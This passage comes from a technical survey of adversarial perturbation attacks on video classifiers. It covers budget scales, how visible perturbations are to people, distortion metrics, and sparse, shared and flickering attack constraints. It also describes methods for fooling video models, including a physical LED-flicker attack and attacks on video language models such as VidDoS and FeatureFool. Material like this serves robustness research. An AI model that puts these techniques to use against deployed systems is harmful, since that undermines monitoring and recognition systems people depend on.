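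Some papers mix scales, so readers have to work out the units. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, give a budget of 16, a step size of 0.005 and a starting perturbation of 0.01/255. Their attack makes 60 updates with Adam, an optimiser that moves each value by at most roughly the step size. On the 0–255 scale, 60 steps of 0.005 would add up to about 0.3 of a pixel level, so the perturbation would never reach the budget of 16. The step size must therefore be on the 0–1 scale, where it equals about 1.3/255, and the budget must mean 16/255.

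A simple precaution is to put the standardisation inside the function that the attack differentiates, so that ε, α and the clipping range all refer to ordinary pixels. Researchers can also measure the largest change in the finished inputs. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), which attacks models that process both images and text, reports that this change was exactly 8/255 in every group of results, so the attack had used the intended budget. *VCR-Bench* lists normalisation and the budget among the choices that make published results on video hard to compare.

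### Customary budgets

Lo and Patel used a budget of 4/255 both to train defended video models and to test them, and Jiang and colleagues also tested at 4/255. Small budgets suit adversarial training because training with larger ones can greatly reduce accuracy on clean videos. Kinfu and Vidal's classifier got 70.1% of clean videos right after training at 4/255, but only 34.3% after training at 12/255 with the same rule for the step size.

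Researchers who compare many models tend to use a budget of 8/255. *VCR-Bench* uses it for white-box attacks because it is a standard value in earlier work. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), a paper on defending image classifiers, also describes it as the typical choice. Larger budgets, such as 10/255 or the 12/255 and 15/255 that Kinfu and Vidal tested, are useful mainly for measuring how accuracy changes above 8/255.

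Wei and colleagues used 16/255 for a harder task, which was to attack video classifiers with perturbations computed on image classifiers, without using the video classifiers' gradients. These perturbations fit the target model less closely, so a larger budget helps to compensate. A transfer attack at 16/255 can therefore be weaker than a white-box attack at 4/255. Universal perturbations, which have to work on many videos, may need an even larger budget. *Just One Moment* used 2/255 to 16/255 for perturbations computed for individual videos and 32/255 to 64/255 for universal ones.

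### Visibility on still images

Viewers can often see perturbations of the size the limit allows, although Wei and colleagues describe the limit as a way to make them imperceptible. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training* reports a survey in which 330 people judged whether each of 50 bird photographs had been altered. Some photographs were clean, and others were perturbed at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255. People did poorly at the smallest budgets, but they identified most of the perturbed images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255.

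*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) found much lower rates with another attack. Participants flagged 42% of its perturbed images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255, although they knew that some images were perturbed. The studies used different images and attacks, and the bird survey began by showing participants an example perturbed at 8/255, which taught them what to look for. These differences could explain the gap.

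The visibility of a perturbation at a given budget seems to depend heavily on the attack method. In another test in *Pushing the Frontier*, ten people each saw 40 images, each perturbed at 16/255 by one of four methods, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the AnyAttack images but only about 30% of the images from each of two other methods. These percentages rank the methods but do not measure how often people would notice each one unprompted.

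### Visibility in motion

A perturbation can be easier or harder to see in video than in a photograph, depending on how it changes between frames. Vision researchers describe this with contrast sensitivity, the inverse of the smallest contrast that a viewer can detect. According to *A Perceptual Model for Eccentricity-dependent Spatio-temporal Flicker Fusion* (2021), sensitivity depends on how fine a pattern is and how fast it changes, and the effect of each depends on the other. Above a critical frequency, people see flickering light as steady, which *Perceptual Visibility Model for Temporal Contrast Changes in Periphery* (2022) attributes to the visual system filtering out fast changes.

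*elaTCSF* (2025), a paper on flicker in displays, starts from a standard formula for sensitivity at a flicker frequency of ω cycles per second:

$$S(\omega) = \xi\,\big|h(\tau, n_1) - \zeta\,h(\kappa\tau, n_2)\big| \qquad \text{with} \qquad h(t, n) = \frac{1}{(1 + 2\pi i\,t\,\omega)^{n}}$$

Its constants come from measurements of human vision: ξ = 148.7, τ = 0.00267, κ = 1.834, ζ = 0.882, n₁ = 15 and n₂ = 16. The formula can be applied to an extreme perturbation with a two-frame cycle, which brightens every pixel in one frame and darkens every pixel in the next. The last column below assumes a mid-grey screen with a pixel value of 128 and brightness proportional to pixel value.

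| Frames per second | Flicker frequency | Sensitivity | Smallest visible contrast | Smallest visible change (× 1/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.5 Hz | 149 | 0.7% | 0.9 |
| 30 | 15 Hz | 122 | 0.8% | 1.1 |
| 60 | 30 Hz | 27 | 3.7% | 4.7 |

At 30 frames per second, a uniform flicker of 8/255 is more than seven times the visibility threshold. At 60 frames per second, it is still visible, but a flicker of 4/255 is not. The exact thresholds vary with the brightness of the screen, the size of the flickering area and its position in the viewer's field of vision, all of which *elaTCSF* adds to the formula. PGD noise is much less uniform. It can brighten one pixel and darken the next, so the changes partly cancel over any larger area. The calculation therefore shows only that an L-infinity budget of 8/255 permits obvious flicker, and a particular attack may produce much less.

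*Just One Moment* tested whether people notice a perturbation while a video is playing. The attack altered only one frame, which appeared for 33 or 40 milliseconds. Fifteen people watched an original video and its perturbed version for three seconds each, then said whether they noticed a difference. They also compared the perturbed frame with its original as still images. In two examples at 8/255, 87% of viewers noticed the change in the still frame, but only 7% and 13% noticed it in the video. Across the whole test, viewers reported a difference less often for attacked videos than for pairs of identical videos, so their few detections were probably guesses. The same viewers easily detected a flickering attack, which shifts the colour of every frame.

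Motion can thus hide a brief change while drawing attention to a repeated one. *Just One Moment* did not show its viewers clip-wide PGD noise. This noise alters every frame, which gives viewers more time to notice it, but its fine pattern is harder to see than a change of colour across the whole screen.

### Measures of distortion

The simplest measure of average distortion is the mean absolute perturbation, (1/n)Σ|δᵢ|. It cannot exceed ε, and it equals ε only if every value changes by ε. Pony and colleagues call it thickness, and also measure roughness, the mean absolute difference between the perturbations of successive frames. A perturbation that is the same in every frame has zero roughness. If every value alternates between +ε and −ε from one frame to the next, the roughness is 2ε, but the thickness is the same as for a constant perturbation of size ε.

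Pony and colleagues computed two perturbations for a video of juggling, one with the lowest thickness they could achieve and the other with the lowest roughness. The first had a thickness of 2.97% of the pixel range and a roughness of 4.84%, and the second had 7.45% and 2.20%. They judged the second less noticeable, although its average change was about 19/255, which is more than a budget of 16/255 allows for any single value. This is their own impression of one video, but it is a clear example of how the L-infinity norm can be a poor guide to visibility.

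Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the largest possible pixel value with the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes. On the 0–255 scale,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

A higher PSNR means less distortion. No squared change can exceed ε², so the mean squared error cannot either. A budget of 8/255 therefore guarantees that

$$\mathrm{PSNR} \;\geq\; 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{8^2} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{8} \approx 30.1\ \text{dB}$$

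The corresponding PSNR floors are 36.1 dB at 4/255, 28.1 dB at 10/255 and 24.0 dB at 16/255. A perturbation reaches the floor only if it changes every value by the full ε. If it changes only one of 16 frames this way and leaves the rest unchanged, the clip's mean squared error falls by a factor of 16. At 8/255, this raises the PSNR from 30.1 to 42.1 dB, even though that frame looks just as bad.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two images. For patches x and y with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_xy, it is

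$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the result stable when the other terms are small. Identical images score 1. Unlike PSNR, SSIM depends on where the noise falls. Suppose random noise of ±8 leaves a patch's mean unchanged and is uncorrelated with its contents. With the usual C₂ of about 58.5, SSIM is 0.98 for a textured patch with a standard deviation of 40, but 0.59 for a smooth one with a standard deviation of 4. This matches the common experience that noise is easier to see in a clear sky than in grass.

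Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes two images through a neural network and measures how much its internal activations differ. Identical images score 0. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compared LPIPS with human judgements of several kinds of attack and found a correlation of 0.94 when the network was AlexNet, an early image classifier. This supports using LPIPS to compare attacks, but it does not give a score below which people see no difference. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence*, perturbations at 8/255 had a mean LPIPS of 0.067, slightly lower than the 0.074 for cropping an image by two pixels and resizing it. Most people would not notice such a crop, yet the paper reports that some of the perturbations were visible on close inspection.

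*RAID* (2025), a dataset of perturbed images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports LPIPS and SSIM at several budgets. Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 raised mean LPIPS by a factor of about 2.7, from 0.09 to 0.24, and lowered mean SSIM from 0.85 to 0.63. *RAID* does not call its perturbations imperceptible at any budget, because a low LPIPS score is evidence of low measured distortion, not of invisibility.

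Netflix developed video multimethod assessment fusion (VMAF) to judge the quality of compressed video. VMAF compares the detail in the original and altered frames, measures the motion in the original, and combines these measurements into a score from 0 to 100 using a model fitted to viewers' ratings. Those ratings mostly concerned compression and resizing, so VMAF may be less reliable for adversarial noise. *VCR-Bench* records it alongside PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS.

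None of these four scores directly measures whether a perturbation flickers. Researchers usually apply SSIM and LPIPS to each frame and average the results, and reversing the sign of a pattern in every second frame barely changes PSNR. *FeatureFool* (2025), a paper on a video attack, therefore adds a measure of temporal inconsistency, which is the difference that remains after one frame is shifted by the estimated motion to match the next. In tests on C3D, raising one of the attack's parameters from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered SSIM only from 0.918 to 0.886 but raised temporal inconsistency from 2.0 to 3.8. *ReToMe-VA* (2024) also reports flicker and motion smoothness separately from the quality of individual frames.

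### Whether to keep the image budgets

The best reason to keep the image budgets for video is that they make results easier to compare. A limit on the change to each pixel value means the same thing for an image and for a clip of any length, and many published results already use 4/255 or 8/255. Some attackers, such as someone trying to get a video past an automated filter, may also not care whether a person would notice the noise. A model that is truly robust at 8/255 is also robust to every smaller perturbation, visible or not.

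A budget of 8/255 is hard to justify for measuring robustness to hidden changes. It is often visible on still images, and on video it allows flicker well above the threshold of human vision. A smaller budget can still expose a model's weakness. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training*, the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-50 fell from 73.7% on clean bird photographs to 0.15% at 1/255, where people had trouble seeing any change.

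The choice of budget can change which defence looks better. On the same photographs, the paper's own training method, which uses automatically generated maps of the important regions, kept 44.0% accuracy at 1/255, compared with 27.8% for standard adversarial training. At 8/255 the standard method did better, with 4.6% accuracy compared with 1.6%. Reporting only 8/255 would have hidden the new method's large advantage against the perturbations that people are least likely to notice. Testing at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, as that paper did, avoids this problem and still allows comparison with earlier work. Tests on video also require a measure of flicker, such as roughness, because two perturbations can have the same ε and look very different in motion.

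## Perturbing every frame, one frame, or all frames alike

Clip-wide PGD can change every frame differently, but attackers often restrict the perturbation further. They may change only a few frames to make the attack less noticeable, repeat one pattern in every frame so that it works whichever frames the model samples, or shift only the overall colour of each frame so that a lamp could produce the effect.

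Papers name these choices inconsistently. "Per-frame" can mean that the pattern differs between frames, or that the attacker computed it for each frame separately. *CAVALRY-V* (2025), an attack on language models that answer questions about videos, uses "frame-wise" in the first sense. "Per-clip" can mean one loss for the whole clip, or one pattern for the whole clip. Writing each type as a constraint on δ is clearer.

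### Constraints on the perturbation

In the table, g_t is the gradient of the clip's loss with respect to frame t, and P = H × W × C is the number of values in a frame. The examples assume a clip of 16 colour frames, each 112 × 112 pixels. All five types also stay within the budget ε.

| Type | Constraint on δ | Free values | Example | Gradient in the PGD update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-wide | None | T × P | 602,112 | g_t for each frame |
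| Frame-by-frame | δ_t depends only on frame t | T × P | 602,112 | Gradient of a loss computed from frame t alone |
| Shared | δ₁ = δ₂ = … = δ_T | P | 37,632 | Sum of g_t over all frames |
| Flickering | One colour offset per frame | T × C | 48 | Sum of g_t over all pixels, for each frame and channel |
| Sparse | δ_t = 0 except in k chosen frames | k × P | 37,632 if k = 1 | g_t in the chosen frames, zero elsewhere |

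The sums follow from the chain rule. If an attacker slightly raises one value of a shared pattern η, the same pixel rises in all T frames, so the loss changes by the sum of the T separate effects. The update is therefore

$$\eta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\Big(\eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\Big)\Big)$$

*Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (2025) averages the frame gradients instead of adding them. This makes no difference in PGD, because the average has the same sign as the sum.

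Clipping to the valid pixel range can make a shared pattern differ between frames. Suppose the pattern adds 8 to a pixel that has the value 250 in one frame and 100 in another. The first can rise only to 255, a change of 5, while the second rises by the full 8. An attacker who needs an exactly repeated pattern has to limit the change at that pixel to +5 in every frame.

A frame-by-frame attack can change as many values as a clip-wide one, but it uses less information. It needs a loss for single frames, for example from an image classifier. The missing information seriously weakens the attack if the video model responds to motion. In the earlier two-pixel example, the best change to frame 1 depended on the pixel in frame 2, which an attacker who sees only frame 1 does not know.

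*Breaking Temporal Consistency* (2023) takes an intermediate approach, repeating a pattern of N frames until it covers the clip. With N = 1 the perturbation is shared, and with N = T it is clip-wide. If N = 4 and the clip has 16 frames, then frames 1, 5, 9 and 13 have the same pattern, and a PGD attacker would add the gradients from those four frames.

The perturbations in that paper are also universal, meaning that the same perturbation works on many videos. This is separate from whether a perturbation is shared, or identical in every frame of a clip, because a universal perturbation may still vary between frames and the attacker may compute a new shared perturbation for each video.

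### A linear example

A small linear example shows how much these constraints can matter. A clip has two frames, each with two grey pixels on the 0–1 scale. The classifier's margin is the score of the true class minus the score of the only other class, and the attack succeeds if it makes the margin negative. The weights, which give the change in the margin per unit change in each pixel, are (3, −1) in frame 1 and (−2, 2) in frame 2. The clean margin is 0.1, and the budget is ε = 8/255.

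| Type | Change to frame 1 | Change to frame 2 | Fall in margin | New margin | Smallest budget that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-wide | (−ε, +ε) | (+ε, −ε) | 8ε = 0.251 | −0.151 | 4/255 |
| One frame | (−ε, +ε) | (0, 0) | 4ε = 0.125 | −0.025 | 7/255 |
| Shared | (−ε, −ε) | (−ε, −ε) | 2ε = 0.063 | 0.037 | 13/255 |
| Flickering | (−ε, −ε) | (0, 0) | 2ε = 0.063 | 0.037 | 13/255 |

The clip-wide attacker moves each pixel in its most harmful direction, so the fall is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 3 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 8. An attacker who alters only one frame causes half that fall, whichever frame it is. A shared pattern must make the same change at a given position in both frames, so the weights at each position add up before the attacker chooses a sign. The sums are 3 − 2 = 1 at the first pixel and −1 + 2 = 1 at the second. A flickering attacker must change both pixels of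 a frame by the same amount, so the weights within each frame add up instead. They sum to 2 in frame 1 and zero in frame 2, so shifting the colour of frame 2 has no effect.

With w_t for the weights of frame t, the largest falls in any linear model are

$$\text{clip-wide: } \epsilon\sum_t \|w_t\|_1 \qquad \text{one frame: } \epsilon\,\max_t \|w_t\|_1$$

$$\text{shared: } \epsilon\,\Big\|\sum_t w_t\Big\|_1 \qquad \text{flickering: } \epsilon\sum_{t,c}\Big|\sum_{p} w_{t,p,c}\Big|$$

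Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, p runs over the pixel positions in a frame and c over the colour channels.

Which restricted attack works best depends on how the gradients vary across frames and pixels, so the order in the example does not always hold. If the weights of a 16-frame clip are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero, perturbing a single frame produces about 1/16 of the clip-wide fall. A shared pattern produces about 1/4, because a sum of 16 such numbers is typically only four times as large as one of them. The shared pattern is then about four times as effective as the single frame, whereas in the example it was half as effective. Flicker produces only about 1/112 of the clip-wide fall if each frame has 112 × 112 pixels. But if all the weights in a frame had the same sign, as they would in a model that responded only to brightness, flicker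 would be as strong as clip-wide noise.

### Why a restricted attack can appear stronger

Every shared, flickering or sparse perturbation within ε is also a permitted clip-wide perturbation. At equal ε, the highest possible loss under the clip-wide constraint is therefore at least as high as under any of the others. If an attacker fools a model at 8/255 by changing one frame, the model is also not robust to clip-wide perturbations at 8/255. The losses that PGD reaches may not follow this order, because PGD may not find the highest-loss perturbation of each type, and a thorough search of a small set can find a higher loss than a poor search of a larger one.

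*Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers* (Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2018) attacks a model that classifies motion in 11-frame clips from UCF101. A network called FlowNet2 estimates the optical flow (the apparent movement of each pixel) between neighbouring frames, and a second network classifies the ten resulting flow fields. Older flow algorithms are difficult to differentiate through, but FlowNet2 is a neural network, so the attacker can backpropagate the loss to the original frames.

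They compared three attacks:

- The one-shot attack applies the fast gradient sign method to all 11 frames, with a single step of size ε.
- The frame-saliency attack ranks the frames by the average absolute size of their gradients. It then perturbs one frame at a time by ε, starting with the highest-ranked, and stops when the label changes. It uses the gradient of the clean clip throughout.
- The refreshed frame-saliency attack recomputes the gradients and the ranking after each frame. It may not change the same frame twice.

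For the budgets in the table, we assume that the paper gives ε on the 0–1 scale, because a budget of 0.005 on the 0–255 scale would be far too small to record in an ordinary image file. Accuracy on the clean clips was 74.01%.

| ε (× 1/255) | One-shot accuracy | Frame-saliency accuracy | Refreshed accuracy | Mean frames changed in refreshed successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 25.74% | 25.25% | 3.80% | 2.94 |
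| 3.8 | 23.63% | 22.08% | 0.78% | 2.37 |
| 8.9 | 12.90% | 11.08% | 0.08% | 2.07 |

At the smallest budget, the refreshed attack changed about three frames per success and reduced accuracy to 3.80%, while the one-shot attack changed all 11 and reduced it to 25.74%. These results don't establish that sparse perturbations are more dangerous than dense ones, because the one-shot attack takes a single step from a single gradient, while the refreshed attack computes a new gradient up to ten times. The fair comparison would be PGD on all 11 frames with a fresh gradient at every step, which Inkawhich and colleagues did not run.

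The ordinary frame-saliency attack does slightly better than the one-shot attack because it can succeed before it has changed every frame. Both attacks use the same gradient, so once the frame-saliency attack has changed all 11 frames, its perturbation is identical to the one-shot perturbation. It therefore succeeds on every clip where the one-shot attack does, and it has ten earlier chances to succeed. The difference of about 0.5 to 2 percentage points consists of clips on which changing some of the frames caused an error, but changing all of them with an outdated gradient did not.

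Averaged over all the budgets, the frame-saliency attack needed to alter only one frame in nearly 60% of its successes, and the refreshed attack in over 40% of its successes. The refreshed attack's share is lower because it also succeeded on many harder clips.

### Sparse perturbations and recurrent models

Wei, Zhu and Su looked for sparse perturbations by optimisation instead of ranking the frames. They set no fixed limit on the change to a pixel. Their attack raises the classification loss ℓ and pays a penalty for the size of the perturbation:

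$$\min_\delta\; \lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\delta_t\|_2 \;-\; \ell(f(X+\delta),\,y)$$

The L2,1 norm is the sum of the L2 norms of the perturbation in each frame, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on it. If an attacker perturbs a single frame with an L2 norm of 1, the L2,1 norm of the whole perturbation is also 1. If the attacker spreads the same squared change evenly over four frames, each frame's perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.5, and the L2,1 norm is 2. The ordinary L2 norm is 1 in both cases, so only the L2,1 norm is lower when the perturbation is confined to one frame.

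The penalty removes the pattern from whole frames because it pulls each frame's pattern towards zero with the same force however small the pattern is. The derivative of ‖δ_t‖₂ is δ_t / ‖δ_t‖₂, which always has length 1. A pattern can grow from zero only if the L2 norm of the loss gradient in that frame is greater than λ. The formula for the derivative divides zero by zero when the pattern is exactly zero, so Wei, Zhu and Su started each value at 0.0001.

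Their target models have a recurrent layer, so a change to an early frame can affect the labels of later frames. In their examples, the perturbations shrank to almost nothing by the end of the video, but the model still mislabeled those nearly clean frames. As a stricter test, they allowed changes only to the first eight frames. The later frames were still mislabeled, except for the last four frames in one of the four examples they show. The effect of a perturbation can therefore fade as the layer processes more clean frames.

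They then varied the number of perturbed frames in 40-frame videos from UCF101.

| Frames perturbed | Videos misclassified | Mean absolute perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.0698 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.6145 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.0504 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.9319 |

The attack could leave 80% of the frames untouched and still fool the model on every video, but it had to change the remaining frames more. The mean perturbation rose about 28-fold from the first row to the last, so these rates do not compare dense and sparse attacks at equal ε. The paper does not make clear which frames the mean covers. If it covered all 40, the single perturbed frame in the last row would have changed by about 77 levels per value on the 0–255 scale, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the change as imperceptible. The mean more plausibly covers only the perturbed frames.

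Wei, Zhu and Su also tested how much the recurrent layer contributes to the attack's success. They attacked four versions of the model by perturbing the first 20 of 40 frames. The attack fooled the two versions with gated memory (LSTM and GRU) on 100% of videos, a plain recurrent version on 95.2%, and a version with no memory, which averaged the frames, on 87.3%. Memory seems to help the attacker, but perturbing half the frames can shift the average enough to fool a model without memory.

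Sparse attacks also take less computation if the attacker shortens the video to the frames being perturbed. One iteration took 2.85 seconds for 40 frames and 0.09 seconds for one frame. This saving depends on the model's recurrent layer, which carries the effect of a perturbation computed on the opening frames into later ones. In a 3D convolutional network or a transformer, the gradient at one frame can also depend on later frames, so the attacker normally has to run the model on the whole clip.

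### Changing a single frame

*Just One Moment* applied the one-frame attack to three 3D convolutional networks, none of which has a recurrent memory. It used 32-frame clips from 4,000 Kinetics-400 videos. The attack took 30 gradient steps on one frame and left the other 31 unchanged. The table gives the share of videos misclassified when the attack targeted each network's most vulnerable frame.

| Model | Most vulnerable frame | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
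|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 31 | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| SlowFast | 29 | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| ir-CSN | 1 | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% |

By the containment argument, there must be clip-wide perturbations that fool these networks at least as often at the same budgets. Attacking a single frame is therefore enough to show that the networks have almost no robustness at 8/255.

The position of the frame mattered greatly for I3D and SlowFast. In I3D, the vulnerable frames were every fourth frame from 3 to 31. The first layer's filters cover five frames and move forward two frames at a time. The average sizes of the weights on those five frames were 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so the last frame has almost 60% of the total. The next layer keeps only every second output. If the first filter is centred on frame 1, the remaining outputs are centred on frames 1, 5, 9 and so on, and their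 most heavily weighted frames are two places later, at 3, 7, 11 and so on, matching the vulnerable frames.

SlowFast processes the clip in two parallel networks. The fast one receives all 32 frames, and the slow one receives every fourth. The vulnerable frames were 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 29, the eight that both networks receive. A change to any other frame can affect the output only through the fast network.

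The early layers of ir-CSN do not skip frames, and its vulnerability varied less from frame to frame. At 16/255, the attack fooled the network on at least 75.4% of videos, no matter which frame was changed. The success rate was somewhat higher near both ends of the clip, which *Just One Moment* tentatively attributes to the blank frames that the network adds there as padding.

An attacker can locate the weak positions without gradients. Random noise of up to 64/255 in one frame rarely changed a label, but it did so most often at those positions, and 100 clips were enough to find them. The attacker still needs to know where the clip begins, because shifting the clip by one frame moves the perturbation to a different position.

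*Just One Moment* also tested Wei, Zhu and Su's attack on these networks. The attack fooled I3D on 81% of videos, SlowFast on 72% and ir-CSN on 68%, less than the one-frame attack achieved at 4/255. The paper attributes this to the networks' lack of a recurrent layer, which the older attack relies on to spread its effect. This explanation is reasonable, but the older attack's settings may also have contributed, since it uses a penalty instead of a fixed budget.

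An attacker can also make the one-frame attack universal by averaging the gradients from many videos before taking the sign. A pattern computed from 1,500 videos with a budget of 32/255 fooled each of the three networks on more than 80% of 1,000 new videos.

### Flickering

A flickering perturbation adds the same colour offset to every pixel of a frame, and the offset changes from frame to frame. Pony and colleagues attacked I3D on clips of 90 frames at 224 × 224 pixels, so their perturbation had 270 free values, compared with 13.5 million for one that changes each pixel separately. They did not use PGD. Like Wei, Zhu and Su, they combined a classification loss with penalties, but their penalties were for thickness (the size of the offsets) and roughness (how sharply the offsets change over time).

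Their classification loss becomes zero once the probability of a wrong class exceeds that of the true class by 0.05. In one run they describe, the offsets grew until the label changed at iteration 40. Soon afterwards, the penalties began to reduce the offsets, while the classification loss kept the wrong class just ahead. The attack therefore ends with a perturbation only slightly stronger than it needs to be. On single videos, it fooled I3D every time with an average offset of 1.0% of the pixel range, or about 2.6/255. On R(2+1)D, a 3D network that takes clips of 16 frames at 112 × 112 pixels, it succeeded on 93% of videos with an average offset of 2.4%. An average does not bound the largest offset, so these results do not correspond to a particular ε.

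Pony and colleagues did set an L-infinity limit when they computed universal flickers. They compared each flicker with the same offsets shuffled, and with offsets picked at random from only the flicker's largest and smallest values. The table gives the share of videos on which each of the three fooled I3D.

| ε | Universal flicker | Same offsets, shuffled | Random extreme offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
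| 5% (12.75/255) | 26.2% | 11.9% | 12.2% |
| 10% (25.5/255) | 58.4% | 22.9% | 23.6% |
| 15% (38.25/255) | 78.1% | 29.3% | 34.2% |
| 20% (51/255) | 93.0% | 42.0% | 48.0% |

The shuffled flicker contains the same numbers as the original, so any difference in their success rates comes from the timing and the choice of colour channel. At the largest budget, the original timing and channels raised the success rate from 42% to 93%. But the random offsets also fooled the model on almost half the videos, so a high success rate at 20% partly reflects how badly I3D handles strong changes in lighting.

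Flicker's main practical advantage is that an attacker can produce it without access to the video file. Pony and colleagues played their patterns through a colour LED bulb in a room and changed I3D's label for the action in front of the camera. Clip-wide noise would be much harder to produce this way, because each pixel needs its own change. *NetFlick* (2023) also limits the attack to one colour offset per frame, but targets neural networks that compress video.

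### Comparisons between attack types

Kinfu and Vidal ran several restricted attacks on the same undefended network, using 100 videos from UCF101. Two of the attacks perturb only part of a frame. Masked PGD changes a rectangular patch at a random position, and the frame-border attack changes the edges. Each result is an average over three settings of the attack.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 93.0% |
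| Frame saliency, one-shot | 0.0% |
| Frame saliency, one frame at a time | 0.0% |
| Masked PGD | 7.0% |
| Frame border | 0.0% |
| Flickering | 42.3% |

The one-shot frame-saliency attack changes every frame, so it isn't sparse, despite its name. The most surprising result is that the frame-border attack succeeded on every video, although it could change only the edges of the picture and the action is usually near the middle. The network evidently uses information from the whole frame, or at least the edges can override the rest.

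Flicker was by far the weakest of the five attacks, which fits its small number of free values. But the table does not rank the attacks at equal ε, because its averages cover different settings for different attacks. An average of 42.3% could come from three similar results, or from an attack that fooled nearly every video in one setting and far fewer in the other two.

The zeros also look odd beside the 2.65% accuracy that the same authors report for clip-wide PGD at 4/255. The one-shot attack takes one step on every frame, so PGD should do at least as well at the same budget. Chance could explain the difference. If 2.65% of all test videos are still classified correctly under an attack, a random sample of 100 will include none of them about 7% of the time. The difference could also come from different budgets, or from the incomplete search that probably explains why PGD left some videos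 correctly classified.

Later papers disagree about whether sparse attacks perform better. *TenAd* (2025) describes attacks that change only key frames, such as the Heuristic attack, as superior to attacks on the whole clip. *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) compared two black-box attacks, the Heuristic attack and VBAD, which changes every frame. On the video classifier TSM with videos from HMDB51, the Heuristic attack had a success rate of 58%, compared with 92% for VBAD, and needed almost six times as many queries. On C3D the success rates were 42% and 78%. The Heuristic attack's mean perturbation on TSM was smaller, at 5.0 compared with 6.4, so key-frame attacks may be superior if the aim is a small average change.

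Ramesh Babu and colleagues report much smaller perturbations for their own attack, which selects both frames and patches. However, on HMDB51, each of its three versions has the same mean perturbation on TSM as on C3D, to three decimal places. This is unlikely for two different networks and may be a copying error, so those figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

### Patterns for newer video models

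Most of these experiments used recurrent or convolutional networks from before 2020. More recent attacks often target video language models, which convert sampled frames into tokens and pass them to a language model. These systems differ in which frames they sample, so a perturbation in one chosen frame may never reach the model. *FeatureFool* derives a pattern from the frame with the most motion in another video and adds it to every frame of the target video, so the pattern is present whichever frames the model samples.

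*VidDoS* (2026), which presents a denial-of-service attack on video language models, argues that changing every pixel slightly is a poor strategy. These models drop some frames and average information over neighbouring regions and times, which weakens fine noise. For example, if a model averages four values perturbed by +ε, −ε, +ε and −ε, the perturbations cancel out. *VidDoS* therefore mainly uses a patch that replaces part of the picture.

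The argument is weaker for white-box PGD on a single video, because the gradient passes through the averaging step and PGD therefore tends to find patterns that survive it, such as +ε in all four places. It is more convincing for universal perturbations like those in *VidDoS*, which must work on videos the attacker has not seen. A patch that replaces pixels outright is also not limited to a small ε, so its success does not show that concentrating a perturbation works better at an equal budget.

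*From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) takes the opposite approach to a shared pattern and tries to make neighbouring frames look unrelated to the model. It adds a loss based on z_t, the vector of features that the model computes for perturbed frame t:

$$L_{TC} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(1 - \cos(z_t,\, z_{t+1})\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The loss is therefore 0 if all the frames have the same features, and it rises as the features of neighbouring frames diverge. Raising it requires the gradients of both frames in each pair, so a frame-by-frame attack cannot use it. The paper hypothesises that breaking the continuity between frames harms both object recognition and event understanding. The loss also does not require the true label, so an attacker can compute a perturbation from a general-purpose video model without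 knowing what task the model will later be adapted for.

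## Frame sampling, clip voting and video compression

PGD computes a perturbation for one clip, but a deployed system may never classify that exact clip. It may choose other frames, slide a window along the video, or average the predictions for several clips and crops. Rounding, resizing and compression may also change the pixel values before they reach the model. A researcher who leaves out some of these steps can overestimate or underestimate the model's robustness, depending on which steps are missing.

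### Which frames the model receives

Tran and colleagues gave C3D 16 consecutive frames, whereas Lo and Patel spread 40 frames evenly over each video. Suppose a video has 64 frames and a classifier accepts 16. Consecutive sampling might take frames 25 to 40 from the middle. Even sampling might take every fourth frame, starting from frame 1 (1, 5, 9, ..., 61) or frame 2 (2, 6, 10, ..., 62). The table shows how many of the 16 frames the model receives are perturbed.

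| Frames the attacker perturbs | Model takes 25 to 40 | Model takes 1, 5, …, 61 | Model takes 2, 6, …, 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 40 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 5, …, 61 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| All 64 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

If an attacker perturbs the evenly spaced frames and the model starts sampling one frame later, the model sees none of the perturbed frames. Perturbed frames that do reach the model may be in a different position in the clip than the attack assumed. For example, frame 25 is seventh in the evenly sampled clip, between frames 21 and 29, but first in the consecutive clip, where frame 26 follows it.

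A system that monitors a live stream usually slides a window along it. If the window is 16 frames long and advances eight frames at a time, the 64-frame video gives seven overlapping clips. A perturbation on frames 25 to 40 covers all of one clip, half of two others and none of the remaining four.

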